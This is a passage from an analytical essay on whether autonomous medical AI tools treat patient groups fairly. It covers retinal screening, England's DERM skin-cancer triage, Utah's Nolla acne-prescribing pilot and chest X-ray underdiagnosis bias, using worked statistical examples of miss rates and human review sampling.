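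Abràmoff and colleagues justify the handheld version's lower sensitivity by comparing the two versions' population achieved sensitivity, which multiplies sensitivity by the share of people tested and the share of tests that give a result. The desktop system has a sensitivity of 87.2% and gives a result in 96.1% of tests, which multiply to 83.8%. For the handheld version, 81.5% and 95.8% multiply to 78.1%. The desktop figure is 1.07 times the handheld figure, so the handheld version finds more cases overall if it reaches at least 7% more people.

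That condition looks easy to meet in a clinic that had no camera, but the measure doesn't show which patients are missed. If richer clinics keep the desktop camera and poorer ones use the handheld, poorer patients will have a miss rate of 18.5% instead of the desktop camera's 12.8%. They would be better off than with no examination, but worse off if the handheld replaced a desktop camera their clinic already had.

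### What an expert's second look adds

In *AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Dow, Khan and colleagues (2023) at Stanford compared the system with human readers at seven clinics. They also tested a combination in which retina specialists re-read the photographs that the software had flagged. They judged each method against an in-person examination.

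| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 95.5% | 60.3% |
| Specialists reading photographs | 69.5% | 96.9% |
| Software, then specialists re-reading positives | 95.5% | 98.2% |

The combination looks better than either alone, but the figures for the software come from only 80 visits. These visits were also unrepresentative, because the clinics referred patients when the software flagged them. The percentages imply that it had flagged 44 of the 80, or 55%, compared with 19% of all the patients it could grade. Weighting the results to match all those patients gives a sensitivity of about 80% and a specificity of about 89%, close to the results of the two company-funded trials. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single missed patient.

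The combination's sensitivity is also hard to reconcile with another of the study's findings. In five cases, the software and the in-person examination both found disease, but the specialists reading the photographs did not. If the specialists had made the final decision on the software's positives, they would have wrongly rejected these five, and the combination would have found about 16 of the 22 diseased patients, or 73%.

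*Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a Korean study of a different product, compared doctors reading every photograph with doctors reading only those the software had flagged. With the software, sensitivity for diabetic retinopathy did fall, from 91.7% to 88.4%, while the doctors' workload fell by more than 90%. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, which sells retinal software.

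Specialists at Stanford helped more clearly by reducing false alarms and reading difficult photographs. The clinics did not use eye drops, and the software could grade only 776 of 1,222 visits (63.5%). When specialists read the rejected photographs, the share of visits with a result rose to 95.6%. Without them, more than a third of patients would have needed another appointment, which is hardest for people who can't easily take time off work or travel. Human review could therefore reduce inequality here even if it found no additional disease.

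A doctor may also notice other diseases. In the pivotal trial, the Wisconsin readers saw a possible sign of glaucoma in 11 participants. The software is not designed to detect glaucoma and referred only five of them. This is a loss for patients who would otherwise have seen a doctor, but not for those who would not have been examined at all.

### Eight systems in London

The best evidence on ethnicity comes from the English screening programme, in a study by researchers with no commercial interest in the products. For *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) invited 25 companies to have their software tested on photographs from north-east London. The eight that took part did not include Digital Diagnostics, the maker of IDx-DR, which had been invited.

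The researchers ran each product on 201,438 screening visits and compared the results with the final human grade. About 32% of the visits were by white patients, 17% by Black patients and 39% by South Asian patients. The table gives miss rates for disease that needed referral and excludes photographs that human graders could not read.

| System | White | Black | South Asian | Black minus white (points) | Black divided by white |
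|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 0.9% | 1.8% | 1.4% | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| EyeArt | 2.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| Eyecheckup AI | 3.6% | 5.8% | 3.9% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| OphtAI | 7.6% | 12.6% | 10.7% | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| DRISTi | 9.0% | 16.1% | 13.6% | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| Remidio | 12.2% | 14.7% | 12.9% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| MONA | 17.5% | 16.0% | 15.4% | −1.5 | 0.9 |
| Retmarker | 12.4% | 19.7% | 17.2% | 7.3 | 1.6 |

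Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that performance was equitable, which is fair for the most dangerous disease but too generous for referable disease as a whole. All eight products detected at least 95.8% of proliferative cases, and for advanced disease each product's sensitivity typically varied by less than 2 percentage points between groups. For referable disease, six of the eight missed cases more often in Black patients than in white patients, two of them by about 7 percentage points. Most of this variation came from patients with mild retinopathy and signs of disease in the macula, who seldom need urgent treatment.

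The choice of product affected the miss rate more than ethnicity did. Among Black patients with referable disease, EyeArt missed 1.5% and Retmarker missed 19.7%. NEC's software had the lowest miss rate overall but flagged 69.5% of patients who did not need referral, so it would save human graders relatively little work.

DRISTi and Retmarker missed more disease among Black patients but also raised fewer false alarms. DRISTi flagged 54.4% of white patients who did not need referral, but only 37.8% of Black patients who did not need it. Both products therefore seem less likely to flag Black patients whether or not they need referral, perhaps because their retinas look different in photographs. A lower threshold would catch more of their disease but also raise more false alarms. Retinal Physician describes a score that measures pigment from the photograph, which would let auditors look for this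 kind of bias without ethnic labels.

Age made a larger difference for some products. MONA missed 9.8% of referable disease in patients under 30 and 23.8% in those aged 75 or over. Human graders also missed more in older patients. The first graders to read the photographs recognised 99.4% of active proliferative cases as needing referral in the youngest group and 91.7% in the oldest.

The argument that automated screening improves access is weakest where most people are already screened, as in England. According to Retinal Physician, 82.7% of people invited for screening there attended in 2017–18, and trained graders read their photographs. Software that cleared patients by itself would mostly replace competent human readings, so missing disease more often in some groups would harm those groups.

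### When attendance outweighs accuracy

A worked example shows how far higher attendance can make up for a higher miss rate. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 people with diabetes, of whom 200 have retinopathy that needs referral. At first, clinics refer everyone to a specialist, who detects 90% of cases among the people who attend from either group, but only 30% of group B attend. The clinics then install software that examines 90% of each group but is less accurate than the specialist, especially for group B.

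| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist: share who attend | 60% | 30% |
| Specialist: sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specialist: cases found | 108 | 54 |
| Specialist: cases not found | 92 | 146 |
| Software: share examined | 90% | 90% |
| Software: sensitivity | 85% | 80% |
| Software: cases found | 153 | 144 |
| Software: cases not found | 47 | 56 |

With the software, the number of group B's cases that nobody finds falls from 146 to 56. The gap between the groups in undetected cases shrinks from 54 to 9, and the ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.2. Among people who are examined, however, group B's miss rate doubles from 10% to 20%, and the number of its diseased members wrongly cleared rises from 6 to 36. A researcher who looked only at examined patients would therefore conclude that the software had introduced bias.

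The advantage disappears in stages if the software is less accurate for group B than this. With group A's results unchanged:

- Below a sensitivity of about 70% for group B, the ratio between the groups' undetected cases is larger than it was with specialists.
- Below 55%, the gap is larger too.
- Below 30%, the software finds fewer of group B's cases than the specialists did.

These limits are generous because so few members of group B were examined before the program. If 80% had already been seeing a specialist, the software would need a sensitivity of 80% to find as many cases as before, even with attendance raised to 90%. Whether the same program helps or harms a group therefore depends partly on how many of its members were already being examined, which can vary by country.

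A patient whom the software flags must also make and keep an appointment with a specialist, whereas a patient whom a specialist diagnoses is already with someone who can arrange treatment. If 64% of flagged patients kept the appointment, as in Baltimore, 92 of group B's diseased patients would reach a specialist, up from the original 54. Group A's number would fall from 108 to 98, unless those who had previously attended were more likely than others to keep the new appointment.

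At least 38% of group B's flagged patients must attend a specialist appointment for more of the group to be seen than before the clinics bought the software. The Baltimore researchers cite attendance of only 5–30% after screening programmes that sent photographs to be read elsewhere. At 30%, only 43 of group B's patients would see a specialist, fewer than before.

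## Skin diagnosis and prescribing without prior review

In England, software called DERM decides that some patients with suspected skin cancer do not need urgent review by a dermatologist. In the US state of Utah, an app has begun a pilot in which it will prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's prior approval. Both work from photographs of skin, so pigment is part of what they assess.

### Why skin images are a hard test

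Inflammation that looks pink or red on pale skin can look purple, brown or grey on dark skin, or barely show. Dark moles and growths also stand out less against dark skin. A program trained mostly on images of pale skin may therefore rely on signs that are weak or absent on dark skin.

For *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues collected 656 photographs of skin growths with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. They matched patients with the palest skin to patients with the darkest by age, sex and type of diagnosis, and tested three programs that had done well on their developers' own images. One program detected 69% of the cancers on the palest skin but only 23% on the darkest, and another detected 41% and 12% for the same groups.

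Dermatologists who judged the photographs without the biopsy results were also less accurate on dark skin, which matters because developers often use such judgments as training labels. When the Stanford team trained the programs further on part of the collection, the accuracy gap between light and dark skin closed, which suggests that a lack of suitable images had caused much of it.

Later programs vary in how evenly they perform across skin tones. The software that Groh and colleagues gave to doctors was about equally accurate on light and dark skin. But in a test described on Dermsquared, a website for dermatologists, a program was significantly more sensitive on lighter skin for all but three conditions, one of which was melanoma. It detected only 23% of cases of postinflammatory hyperpigmentation, the dark marks that acne and other inflammation can leave.

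Developers have a better excuse for having few images of skin cancer on dark skin than for having few of acne, which is common in people of every skin tone. In the UK, melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, the more dangerous common skin cancers, are 20 to 30 times as likely in white people as in people from other ethnic groups, so even a determined company would struggle to collect many images of them on dark skin.

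### How DERM discharges patients

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) evaluates treatments for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) describes how hospitals use DERM, an AI technology made by the London company Skin Analytics. A general practitioner (GP) first refers the patient to the urgent pathway for suspected skin cancer, which is supposed to confirm or rule out cancer within 28 days. Trained staff then photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and DERM classifies it as one of several types, including three kinds of cancer. If the lesion has features of more than one type, DERM classifies it as the most serious of them.

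If DERM classifies the lesion as benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice on what changes to watch for. If it finds cancer or a possible precursor, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely. As in autonomous eye screening, no specialist sees the patients the software wrongly clears. Hospitals can add a "second read", in which a clinician checks DERM's decision before the patient leaves.

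DERM can't assess lesions under hair, on mucous membranes, on the palms or soles, or around the nails, and about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible. Excluding the palms and soles gives Black and Asian patients some protection. They are more likely than white patients to have lesions there, and these lesions, which carry a higher risk of cancer, usually go straight to a dermatologist.

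The case for automation rests on long waiting times. According to NICE, only 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* reports that in 2023/24, GPs referred more than 650,000 people to the urgent pathway, and 120,000 of them waited more than 28 days to have cancer diagnosed or ruled out. It estimates that DERM could discharge around 30% of cases.

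DERM has a Class III CE mark, the European approval for medical devices in the highest risk class, and the mark covers use without a second read. In May 2025, NICE's committee decided that the NHS could use DERM for three years while Skin Analytics collects further evidence, after first proposing only more research. Hospitals can already pay for it from their core budgets, and 25 NHS organisations use it, according to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*. NHS England advises new sites to begin with a second read and drop it once they trust their own procedures, but to keep it for patients with black or brown skin.

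### Accuracy with and without a second reader

The newest figures cover December 2023 to November 2025. Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* reports a sensitivity of 98% for all skin cancers, based on 9,742 cases, and 97% for melanoma, based on 1,889. DERM therefore missed about 57 melanomas. McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, who all work for Skin Analytics, describe the underlying study in *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*.

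In that study, a dermatologist gave a second read to every lesion, including the ones DERM had classified as benign. This is better than counting only the cancers that turn up later, but it can still miss errors, because the dermatologist's opinion was the standard for benign lesions that nobody biopsied. If the dermatologist and DERM both mistook a cancer for a harmless mole, DERM's classification would have counted as correct.

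The studies comparing DERM with doctors are smaller. In one study that NICE considered, DERM detected 94% of cancers and dermatologists working from photographs detected 97%. In another, DERM detected 96% and dermatologists who saw the patients in person detected 93.8%. The confidence intervals overlapped in both, and neither study tested whether the methods were equivalent. DERM was clearly worse than the face-to-face dermatologists at ruling out cancer in people who did not have it, with a specificity of 45% against 77.4%.

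NICE's external reviewers also estimated that if DERM alone detects 95% of cancers, a clinician's review could raise this to about 98%. The clinician would then be catching about 60% of the cancers DERM missed. This is one of the few estimates of a catch rate for deployed diagnostic software, but it is only an average over all patients.

To make those extra detections, second readers also call back many patients who don't have cancer. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023) reported in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* that second readers at two NHS hospitals overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's decisions to discharge. Suppose 1,000 patients have one lesion each and 60 have cancer. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%, close to what the two hospitals found, DERM would discharge 661 people, including 3 with cancer. Second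 readers would call back between 264 and 330 of them and find about 2 of the 3 cancers. That is roughly 150 to 180 extra patients for each extra cancer found. This estimate is rough because the inputs come from different studies, but it explains why hospitals might want to stop the second read.

Skin Analytics estimates that dropping the second read would save a hospital organisation with 10,000 urgent referrals about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000. Those appointments could go to other waiting patients, so the second read can also delay someone else's diagnosis.

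### What is known about black and brown skin

Skin Analytics reports that DERM has correctly identified every melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma it has assessed since 2020 in people with Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI, the two darkest on the scale. The company does not say how many cancers this includes, so readers cannot judge how strong the evidence is.

People with these skin types make up 6% to 8% of its NHS cases, or about 16,000 to 21,000 of the 260,000 patients it reports. That is enough to measure the false alarm rate. But the miss rate can be measured only in patients with cancer, and fewer than 0.5% of skin cancers in the UK are in Black and Asian patients. If 0.5% of the 9,742 cancers in the latest figures were in people with the darkest skin, there would be about 49. If DERM missed 6% of such cancers, three times its average, it would still have about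 a 5% chance of detecting all 49. For melanoma the number would be about 9, and detecting all 9 would be compatible with a miss rate as high as 28%.

The true counts could be higher, since the company's claim covers more years, but its clinical trials add almost nothing. Marsden, Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology*, found no cancers in participants with skin types V and VI. Only 2.2% of their participants had type IV, V or VI skin. They suggest that a robust test on darker skin may be possible only after a product is in general use.

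NICE responded by keeping the second read for people with black or brown skin. Its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) defines this as skin types V and VI and calls for a second read throughout the three years. The plan also lists accuracy on these skin types as essential evidence, without which NICE's committee will not recommend DERM for routine use. It rates the current evidence as limited. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026.

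Skin Analytics' platform sends a patient with type V or VI skin to a clinician if DERM would otherwise discharge them. The company says this affects only 2% to 4% of patients, so the burden is small. It also points out that NICE's advice is guidance that hospitals can consider locally, so some could choose to drop the second read for all patients.

Keeping human review only for people with the darkest skin changes how their miss rate compares with everyone else's. Suppose DERM misses 5% of cancers in both groups, and second readers catch 60% of the cancers it misses on the darkest skin. The final miss rate would then be 2% for the darkest skin and 5% for everyone else. If DERM instead missed 12.5% of cancers on the darkest skin, the final rates would be equal, so the second read could make up for software that is two and a half times as likely to miss cancers in that group.

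This calculation assumes that clinicians catch as many errors on dark skin as on light. In the Stanford photographs and in the experiment by Groh and colleagues, doctors were less accurate on dark skin. If second readers caught only 30% of DERM's misses on dark skin, an initial miss rate of 12.5% would fall only to 8.8%. The final rates for dark and light skin would be equal only if DERM initially missed about 7% of cancers on dark skin. Requiring a human check protects patients with dark skin only to the extent that clinicians can recognise cancer in them.

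Under the rule, someone with type IV skin, often described as olive or light brown, can leave the pathway without a second read, but classifying skin type by eye is imprecise. Clinical experts told NICE that studies should instead measure skin tone with a spectrophotometer.

### The patients DERM never sees

A larger inequality may arise before anyone uses the software. Skin Analytics told NICE that GPs mistakenly send a third of high-risk skin cancers to the routine queue, where patients may wait up to 12 months. It added that Black and Asian patients are more likely to be in this queue because clinicians are less accurate at assessing their skin. DERM can't find these cancers while hospitals use it only on the urgent pathway.

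The company argues that automation would still help, because dermatologists who spend less time on harmless moles can see routine patients sooner. This benefit is less direct than in eye screening, because DERM is mostly used on people who already have an urgent referral. Routine patients would gain only if hospitals spent the saved time on them.

NICE was unsure that DERM would save much time. DERM can recognise only a limited range of harmless conditions, so a patient it clears of cancer may still need a diagnosis for something else, such as an inflammatory disease. A dermatologist might have made that diagnosis at the urgent appointment. If those patients join the routine queue instead, the queue could grow, and people with dark skin who are in it with cancer would wait longer. Using DERM earlier, to help GPs decide whom to refer urgently, would address the inequality more directly. The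 company already runs some services in primary care.

### An app that prescribes acne treatment

Nolla Health's app, Nolla Derm, treats a much less dangerous condition than the one DERM assesses, but it has more authority. DERM can only decide who needs further attention, while Nolla's software will choose a medicine and send the prescription to a pharmacy.

The company offers it to adults in Utah with mild to moderate acne, in a one-year pilot that ends in October 2027. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes the process. A patient scans their face with the app, which costs $4.99 a month, and fills in a form about their medical history. The software identifies the acne, rates how oily the skin is and calculates a severity score. It uses these results and the patient's answers to choose from eight approved topical treatments.

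According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the company says its software can't improvise a treatment. This restriction makes the software easier to audit for bias than a chatbot that can write anything. Because the software can prescribe only eight medicines, an auditor could compare how often it gives each one to patients with equally severe acne but different skin tones.

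Utah can allow this because its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a limited trial. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) binds Nolla to the testing, safety measures and oversight in the company's own proposal, which is attached to the contract as a schedule. The state stresses that the agreement is not an endorsement. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the software causes.

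News accounts agree that doctors will gradually withdraw, but differ on the details.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | TechSpot, citing Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 patients; a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it | 100 prescriptions; a doctor reviews each before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Second | 500 patients; doctors review prescriptions afterwards, every day | Next 400 patients; a doctor reviews prescriptions afterwards, every week |
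| Third | Doctors review a sample every week | A doctor reviews at least 10% of prescriptions every month |

The two accounts of the second stage may both refer to a total of 500 patients, the first 100 plus the next 400. The timing of the reviews matters more to a patient. If the software prescribes an unsuitable cream, a daily review could stop the treatment after one or two applications, while a monthly review might come after the patient has used it for weeks. In both accounts, doctors would leave many of the third-stage prescriptions unchecked.

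Neither account mentions any requirement to report results by skin tone. The agreement provides for statistical validation and lets Nolla share de-identified records with state-vetted outside auditors, but they could compare results across skin tones only if the records included skin tone. In a separate form, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the Utah Department of Commerce asks applicants which vulnerable groups could use their product and how they expect it to affect equity in healthcare. That may prompt a company to think about bias, but predicting bias before launch does not replace measuring it.

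### What doctors would notice

Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its software's recommendations in real cases. If 5% of patients had dark skin, and clinicians disagreed with 12% of the recommendations for them and 3.6% of those for everyone else, the overall rate of agreement would still be about 96%.

Monitoring during the pilot might not reveal such a problem either. Suppose again that 5% of patients have dark skin, and that doctors disagree with 12% of these patients' prescriptions instead of the usual 4%. Among 500 patients, 25 would have dark skin, and doctors who reviewed all 25 would disagree with three prescriptions on average. If each prescription is independent of the others, the chance of no disagreements is 0.88^25, or 4%, and the chance of exactly one is 14%. Doctors would therefore have an 18% chance of seeing at most one disagreement, even though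 the software's error rate for this group was three times the usual rate.

Finding more than one disagreement among the 25 would not establish whether the rate for dark-skinned patients was triple the usual 4%. If the company investigated whenever doctors found three or more disagreements, it would detect a tripled rate 59% of the time. It would raise a false alarm 8% of the time when the rate was 4%.

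Sampling makes the problem far worse, as the following table shows. It assumes a true disagreement rate of 12% for patients with dark skin.

| Prescriptions that doctors review | Dark-skinned patients among them | Disagreements expected for these patients | Chance of finding at most one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the first 100 | 5 | 0.6 | 89% |
| All of 500 | 25 | 3 | 18% |
| A random 10% of 500 | 2.5 on average | 0.3 | 96% |
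| A random 10% of 5,000 | 25 on average | 3 | 20% |

The software begins to act alone after the first 100 patients. By then, doctors would have seen only five patients with dark skin, and would more likely than not have agreed with all five prescriptions. If doctors reviewed a random 10% of 500 patients, there is a 74% chance that they would agree with every prescription they saw for dark-skinned patients. Nolla would need 5,000 patients for a 10% sample to include as many dark-skinned patients as a full review of 500.

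A better sampling plan would need no extra reviews. Doctors who can review 50 of 500 prescriptions could check all 25 for patients with dark skin and 25 of the others. After 5,000 patients, reviewing 10% of prescriptions this way would have covered all 250 patients with dark skin. The doctors would expect about 30 disagreements in that group if the rate were 12% but only 10 if it were 4%, a difference that would be very hard to miss. England's rule for DERM already works in a similar way, concentrating human review on the patients about whom least is known while taking little of clinicians' time.

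Nolla could sample this way by automatically estimating skin tone from the photographs its app already takes, although indoor lighting would make some estimates wrong. Asking patients to choose from a set of colour swatches might be simpler.

Even a complete review measures only how often the software and the doctor disagree, not how often they are wrong. If inflammation is hard to see on dark skin, both may underrate the acne and agree on a treatment that is too weak, so a low number of disagreements could be falsely reassuring. A follow-up photograph of each patient after two or three months would show whether the treatment had worked, without relying on anyone's first impression.

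### Is acne low-risk for everyone?

Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, argues that the app improves access to healthcare. The company says that about one in three Americans live in areas with poor access, and that an app can give them a treatment in minutes. It also hopes the app will relieve dermatologists of routine acne cases, leaving them more time for complicated patients, including those at risk of skin cancer. Wenus told reporters that the only side effects of the eight treatments are skin irritation or dryness.

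This is a reasonable argument for starting with acne. A cream that fails is much less serious than a missed melanoma, and the patient can see that it failed and go to a doctor. As in eye screening, wider access could make up for lower accuracy in one group. That depends on who signs up, and most people with no other access to care may not download a skincare app.

However, the risk varies with skin tone. Irritation that fades within days on pale skin can leave dark marks on brown or black skin that last for months, and many patients find these marks more distressing than the acne. A treatment that irritates the skin may therefore do more harm to patients with dark skin, even if the software prescribes it equally often across skin tones.

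Errors in severity scores could also leave some patients undertreated. The pilot excludes severe acne, so the score helps decide who should see a doctor instead. If the software underrates inflammation on dark skin, it would rate some severe cases as moderate, and those patients would receive a cream when they needed stronger treatment. Severe acne can scar, and a fixed list of mild medicines does not protect against undertreatment.

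### Objections to Utah's approach

Nolla's pilot follows a more contentious one by the company Doctronic, which has used AI since January 2026 to renew prescriptions in Utah for long-term conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's commentary, explains that doctors must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which they review a random sample of about 10%. A group that makes up 5% of patients would account for about 12 of the 250. If the software made a harmful mistake in 5% of that group's renewals, the first 250 would more likely than not include at most one such mistake.

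In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board sent a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the state's reply the next day, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Utah later approved Nolla's pilot and two others that had not begun by early October. One of those two will renew routine prescriptions, and the other will design exercise plans for women who need pelvic floor therapy. Nolla says it worked with the medical board before launching.

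The consumer group Public Citizen objects to how these pilots phase out review. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) draws on articles by the legal scholars Michelle Mello and Sara Gerke to warn that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". For small groups of patients, the sampling figures support this objection. Doctors can learn a lot about average performance from the first few hundred patients, but they will have seen too few members of a minority to know whether the software is ready to treat them unsupervised. A fairer rule would let the software act alone for each group only after doctors had reviewed enough prescriptions for that group. However, patients in small groups would wait longer for a faster service, with no benefit if the software turned out to work equally well for them.

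Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, also doubts whether Utah can authorise such a service by itself. She told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own laws but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. The agreement with Utah leaves federal law in force. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a device, but only if it does not analyse medical images and clinicians can check the basis for its advice. Nolla's app analyses photographs of faces and will eventually prescribe before a doctor reviews the case, so it seems unlikely to qualify.

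FDA review would subject the evidence to outside scrutiny before the software treated patients alone. But it would not guarantee results broken down by skin tone, since the agency has cleared most AI devices without a reported bias assessment. NICE's condition for DERM is stricter here, because Skin Analytics must produce evidence on the darkest skin or lose its chance of routine use in the NHS. Utah could attach a similar condition to any extension of Nolla's pilot without waiting for the FDA.

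## Chest X-rays and mammograms reported as normal by software alone

Most screening mammograms show no cancer and many chest X-rays show no disease, but radiologists usually have to read them all. Some companies now offer software that reports an image by itself when it looks clearly normal and sends every other image to a radiologist. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* lists growing workload, a shortage of doctors and pressure on budgets as reasons for wanting this.

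### Only one kind of mistake

The software scores how suspicious each image looks and reports it as normal if the score is below a threshold that the developer sets. A radiologist reads the remaining images, as they would have without the software, so a healthy patient whose image scores too high loses little. The only mistake the software can make by itself is therefore to report an abnormal image as normal. As in autonomous eye screening, no specialist sees the patients it wrongly clears.

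Developers can make such misses rare by choosing a very cautious threshold, but the software then clears fewer images. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites studies, including one by Plesner and colleagues in 2023, in which the software had a sensitivity above 99% but a specificity of only 28% to 67%. Specificity here is the share of normal images that the software would report without a radiologist. If half of a hospital's 10,000 X-rays were normal, the software would correctly clear between 1,400 and 3,350 of them. At a sensitivity of 99%, it would also wrongly clear 50 of the 5,000 abnormal ones.

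### What 99% can hide

Suppose a developer sets the threshold so that the software detects 99% of disease overall. The software detects 95% of the cases in a smaller group, which makes up 10% of the people with disease.

| | Smaller group | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with disease | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Reported as normal | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 99.4% | 99% |
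| Misses per 10,000 cases in the group | 500 | 56 | 100 |

Members of the smaller group are nine times as likely as everyone else to have their disease missed, and they account for half of all missed cases. Overall sensitivity barely reflects this disparity, since it would rise by less than half a percentage point if the software detected 99.4% of cases in both groups.

In a trial with 300 diseased patients, about 30 of them from the smaller group, the software would have a 21% chance of detecting the disease in all 30.

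### Underdiagnosis in chest X-ray models

The best-known evidence of such differences comes from Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained models on three public collections of X-rays, from a Boston hospital (MIMIC-CXR), Stanford Hospital (CheXpert) and the US National Institutes of Health (ChestX-ray14), and on all three combined. The three collections contain 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. The models learned to predict which diseases on a list each image showed, or "no finding" if it showed none of them.

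The researchers measured how often the models labeled patients "no finding" when their records listed a disease. In the Boston data, this underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid than for other groups. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in the Stanford and combined data. In the data from the National Institutes of Health, men and people over 80 had the highest rates, perhaps because few patients were over 80 and the institutes admit only people with illnesses they are studying.

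The disadvantages often compounded. Hispanic women had a higher underdiagnosis rate than white women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. But the smallest combined groups did not always have the highest rates, so a lack of training images can't fully explain the differences.

Groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms, so the models were biased towards labelling patients in some groups healthy. If the models had only been less accurate for those groups, they would probably have made more of both errors. A bias towards "healthy" is the most dangerous kind for software that issues only normal reports.

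Software can miss disease more often in one group than in another even if its normal reports for that group are more reliable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 younger patients have a disease and 300 of 1,000 older patients do. The software misses 10% of the younger patients' cases and 5% of the older patients', and correctly clears 80% of healthy people in both groups. It then wrongly clears 10 of the 730 younger patients it reports as normal (1.4%), but 15 of the 575 older ones (2.6%). A hospital that checked only what share of its normal reports were wrong would conclude that older patients were worse off, although a younger patient with the disease was twice as likely to be missed. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this kind of reversal by age and sex.

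One limit on what the study can show about autonomous reporting is that its labels came from programs that extracted diagnoses from radiologists' written reports. If the programs read the reports correctly, every recorded miss was an image in which a radiologist had found something. Disease that the radiologists overlooked did not count as a miss, either for them or for the models. The study can therefore show that the models missed disease unequally, but not whether they did so more unequally than radiologists.

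The patients also differed from those whose X-rays a hospital would want software to report on its own. The Boston data include race and insurance only for people who had been in intensive care. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the whole collection has too many critically ill patients to represent an ordinary hospital.

The models' threshold was also less cautious than one for autonomous use would be, because the researchers chose it to balance misses against false alarms. A more cautious threshold would shrink the gap in miss rates between groups but could increase their ratio. Suppose diseased patients' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups but a lower average in the smaller group. A threshold that misses 0.56% of everyone else's cases and 5% of the smaller group's, as in the table, has a gap of 4.4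 points and a ratio of 9. On the same curves, a threshold that misses 20% of everyone else's cases would miss 52% of the smaller group's, which is a gap of 32 points but a ratio of only 2.6.

### The dispute over causes

Critics accepted that the models' error rates differed but questioned whether this showed bias. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that differences in age and in how common disease is could produce the same pattern. (Glocker worked part-time for two medical technology companies.) In the Stanford data, 7% of white women over 40 had no finding, compared with 21% of Black women under 40. The odds that an X-ray showed disease were therefore about 13 to 1 for the older women and 4 to 1 for the younger ones. If a model can tell the two groups apart, it will give the same faint shadow a higher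 disease score in the older women. With one threshold for everyone, it will miss more disease in the younger women and raise fewer false alarms about them.

The researchers took the test images from the same collections as the training images, so any disease that doctors had overlooked was missing from the test labels too. The test would therefore count detecting that disease as a false alarm and missing it as a correct result. The labels were also unreliable for all patients. Bernhardt and colleagues cite an accuracy score (F1) of only 0.76 out of 1 for the Stanford program's "no finding" label, judged against radiologists.

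Differences in how common disease is in each group fit the results better than overlooked disease does. Overlooked disease could hide a model's bias, or make a fair model appear to raise too many false alarms about underserved patients, but the underserved groups in this study had fewer false alarms than others. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, also objected to drawing conclusions about bias without adjusting for other differences between the groups.

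The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Bernhardt and colleagues say that developers can correct for differences in disease rates between groups by reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds, but that biased labels probably require experts to relabel the images. The cause makes no difference to a patient whose pneumonia the software misses. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already argued that miss rates should be equal across groups, even where a disease is rarer in one of them.

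Setting a separate threshold for each group has practical problems. The software would need a record of each patient's group, and people do not always describe their race consistently. Covering every combination of two sexes, five age bands and six racial groups would also take 60 thresholds, many of them based on very few patients.

### Models can infer race from an X-ray

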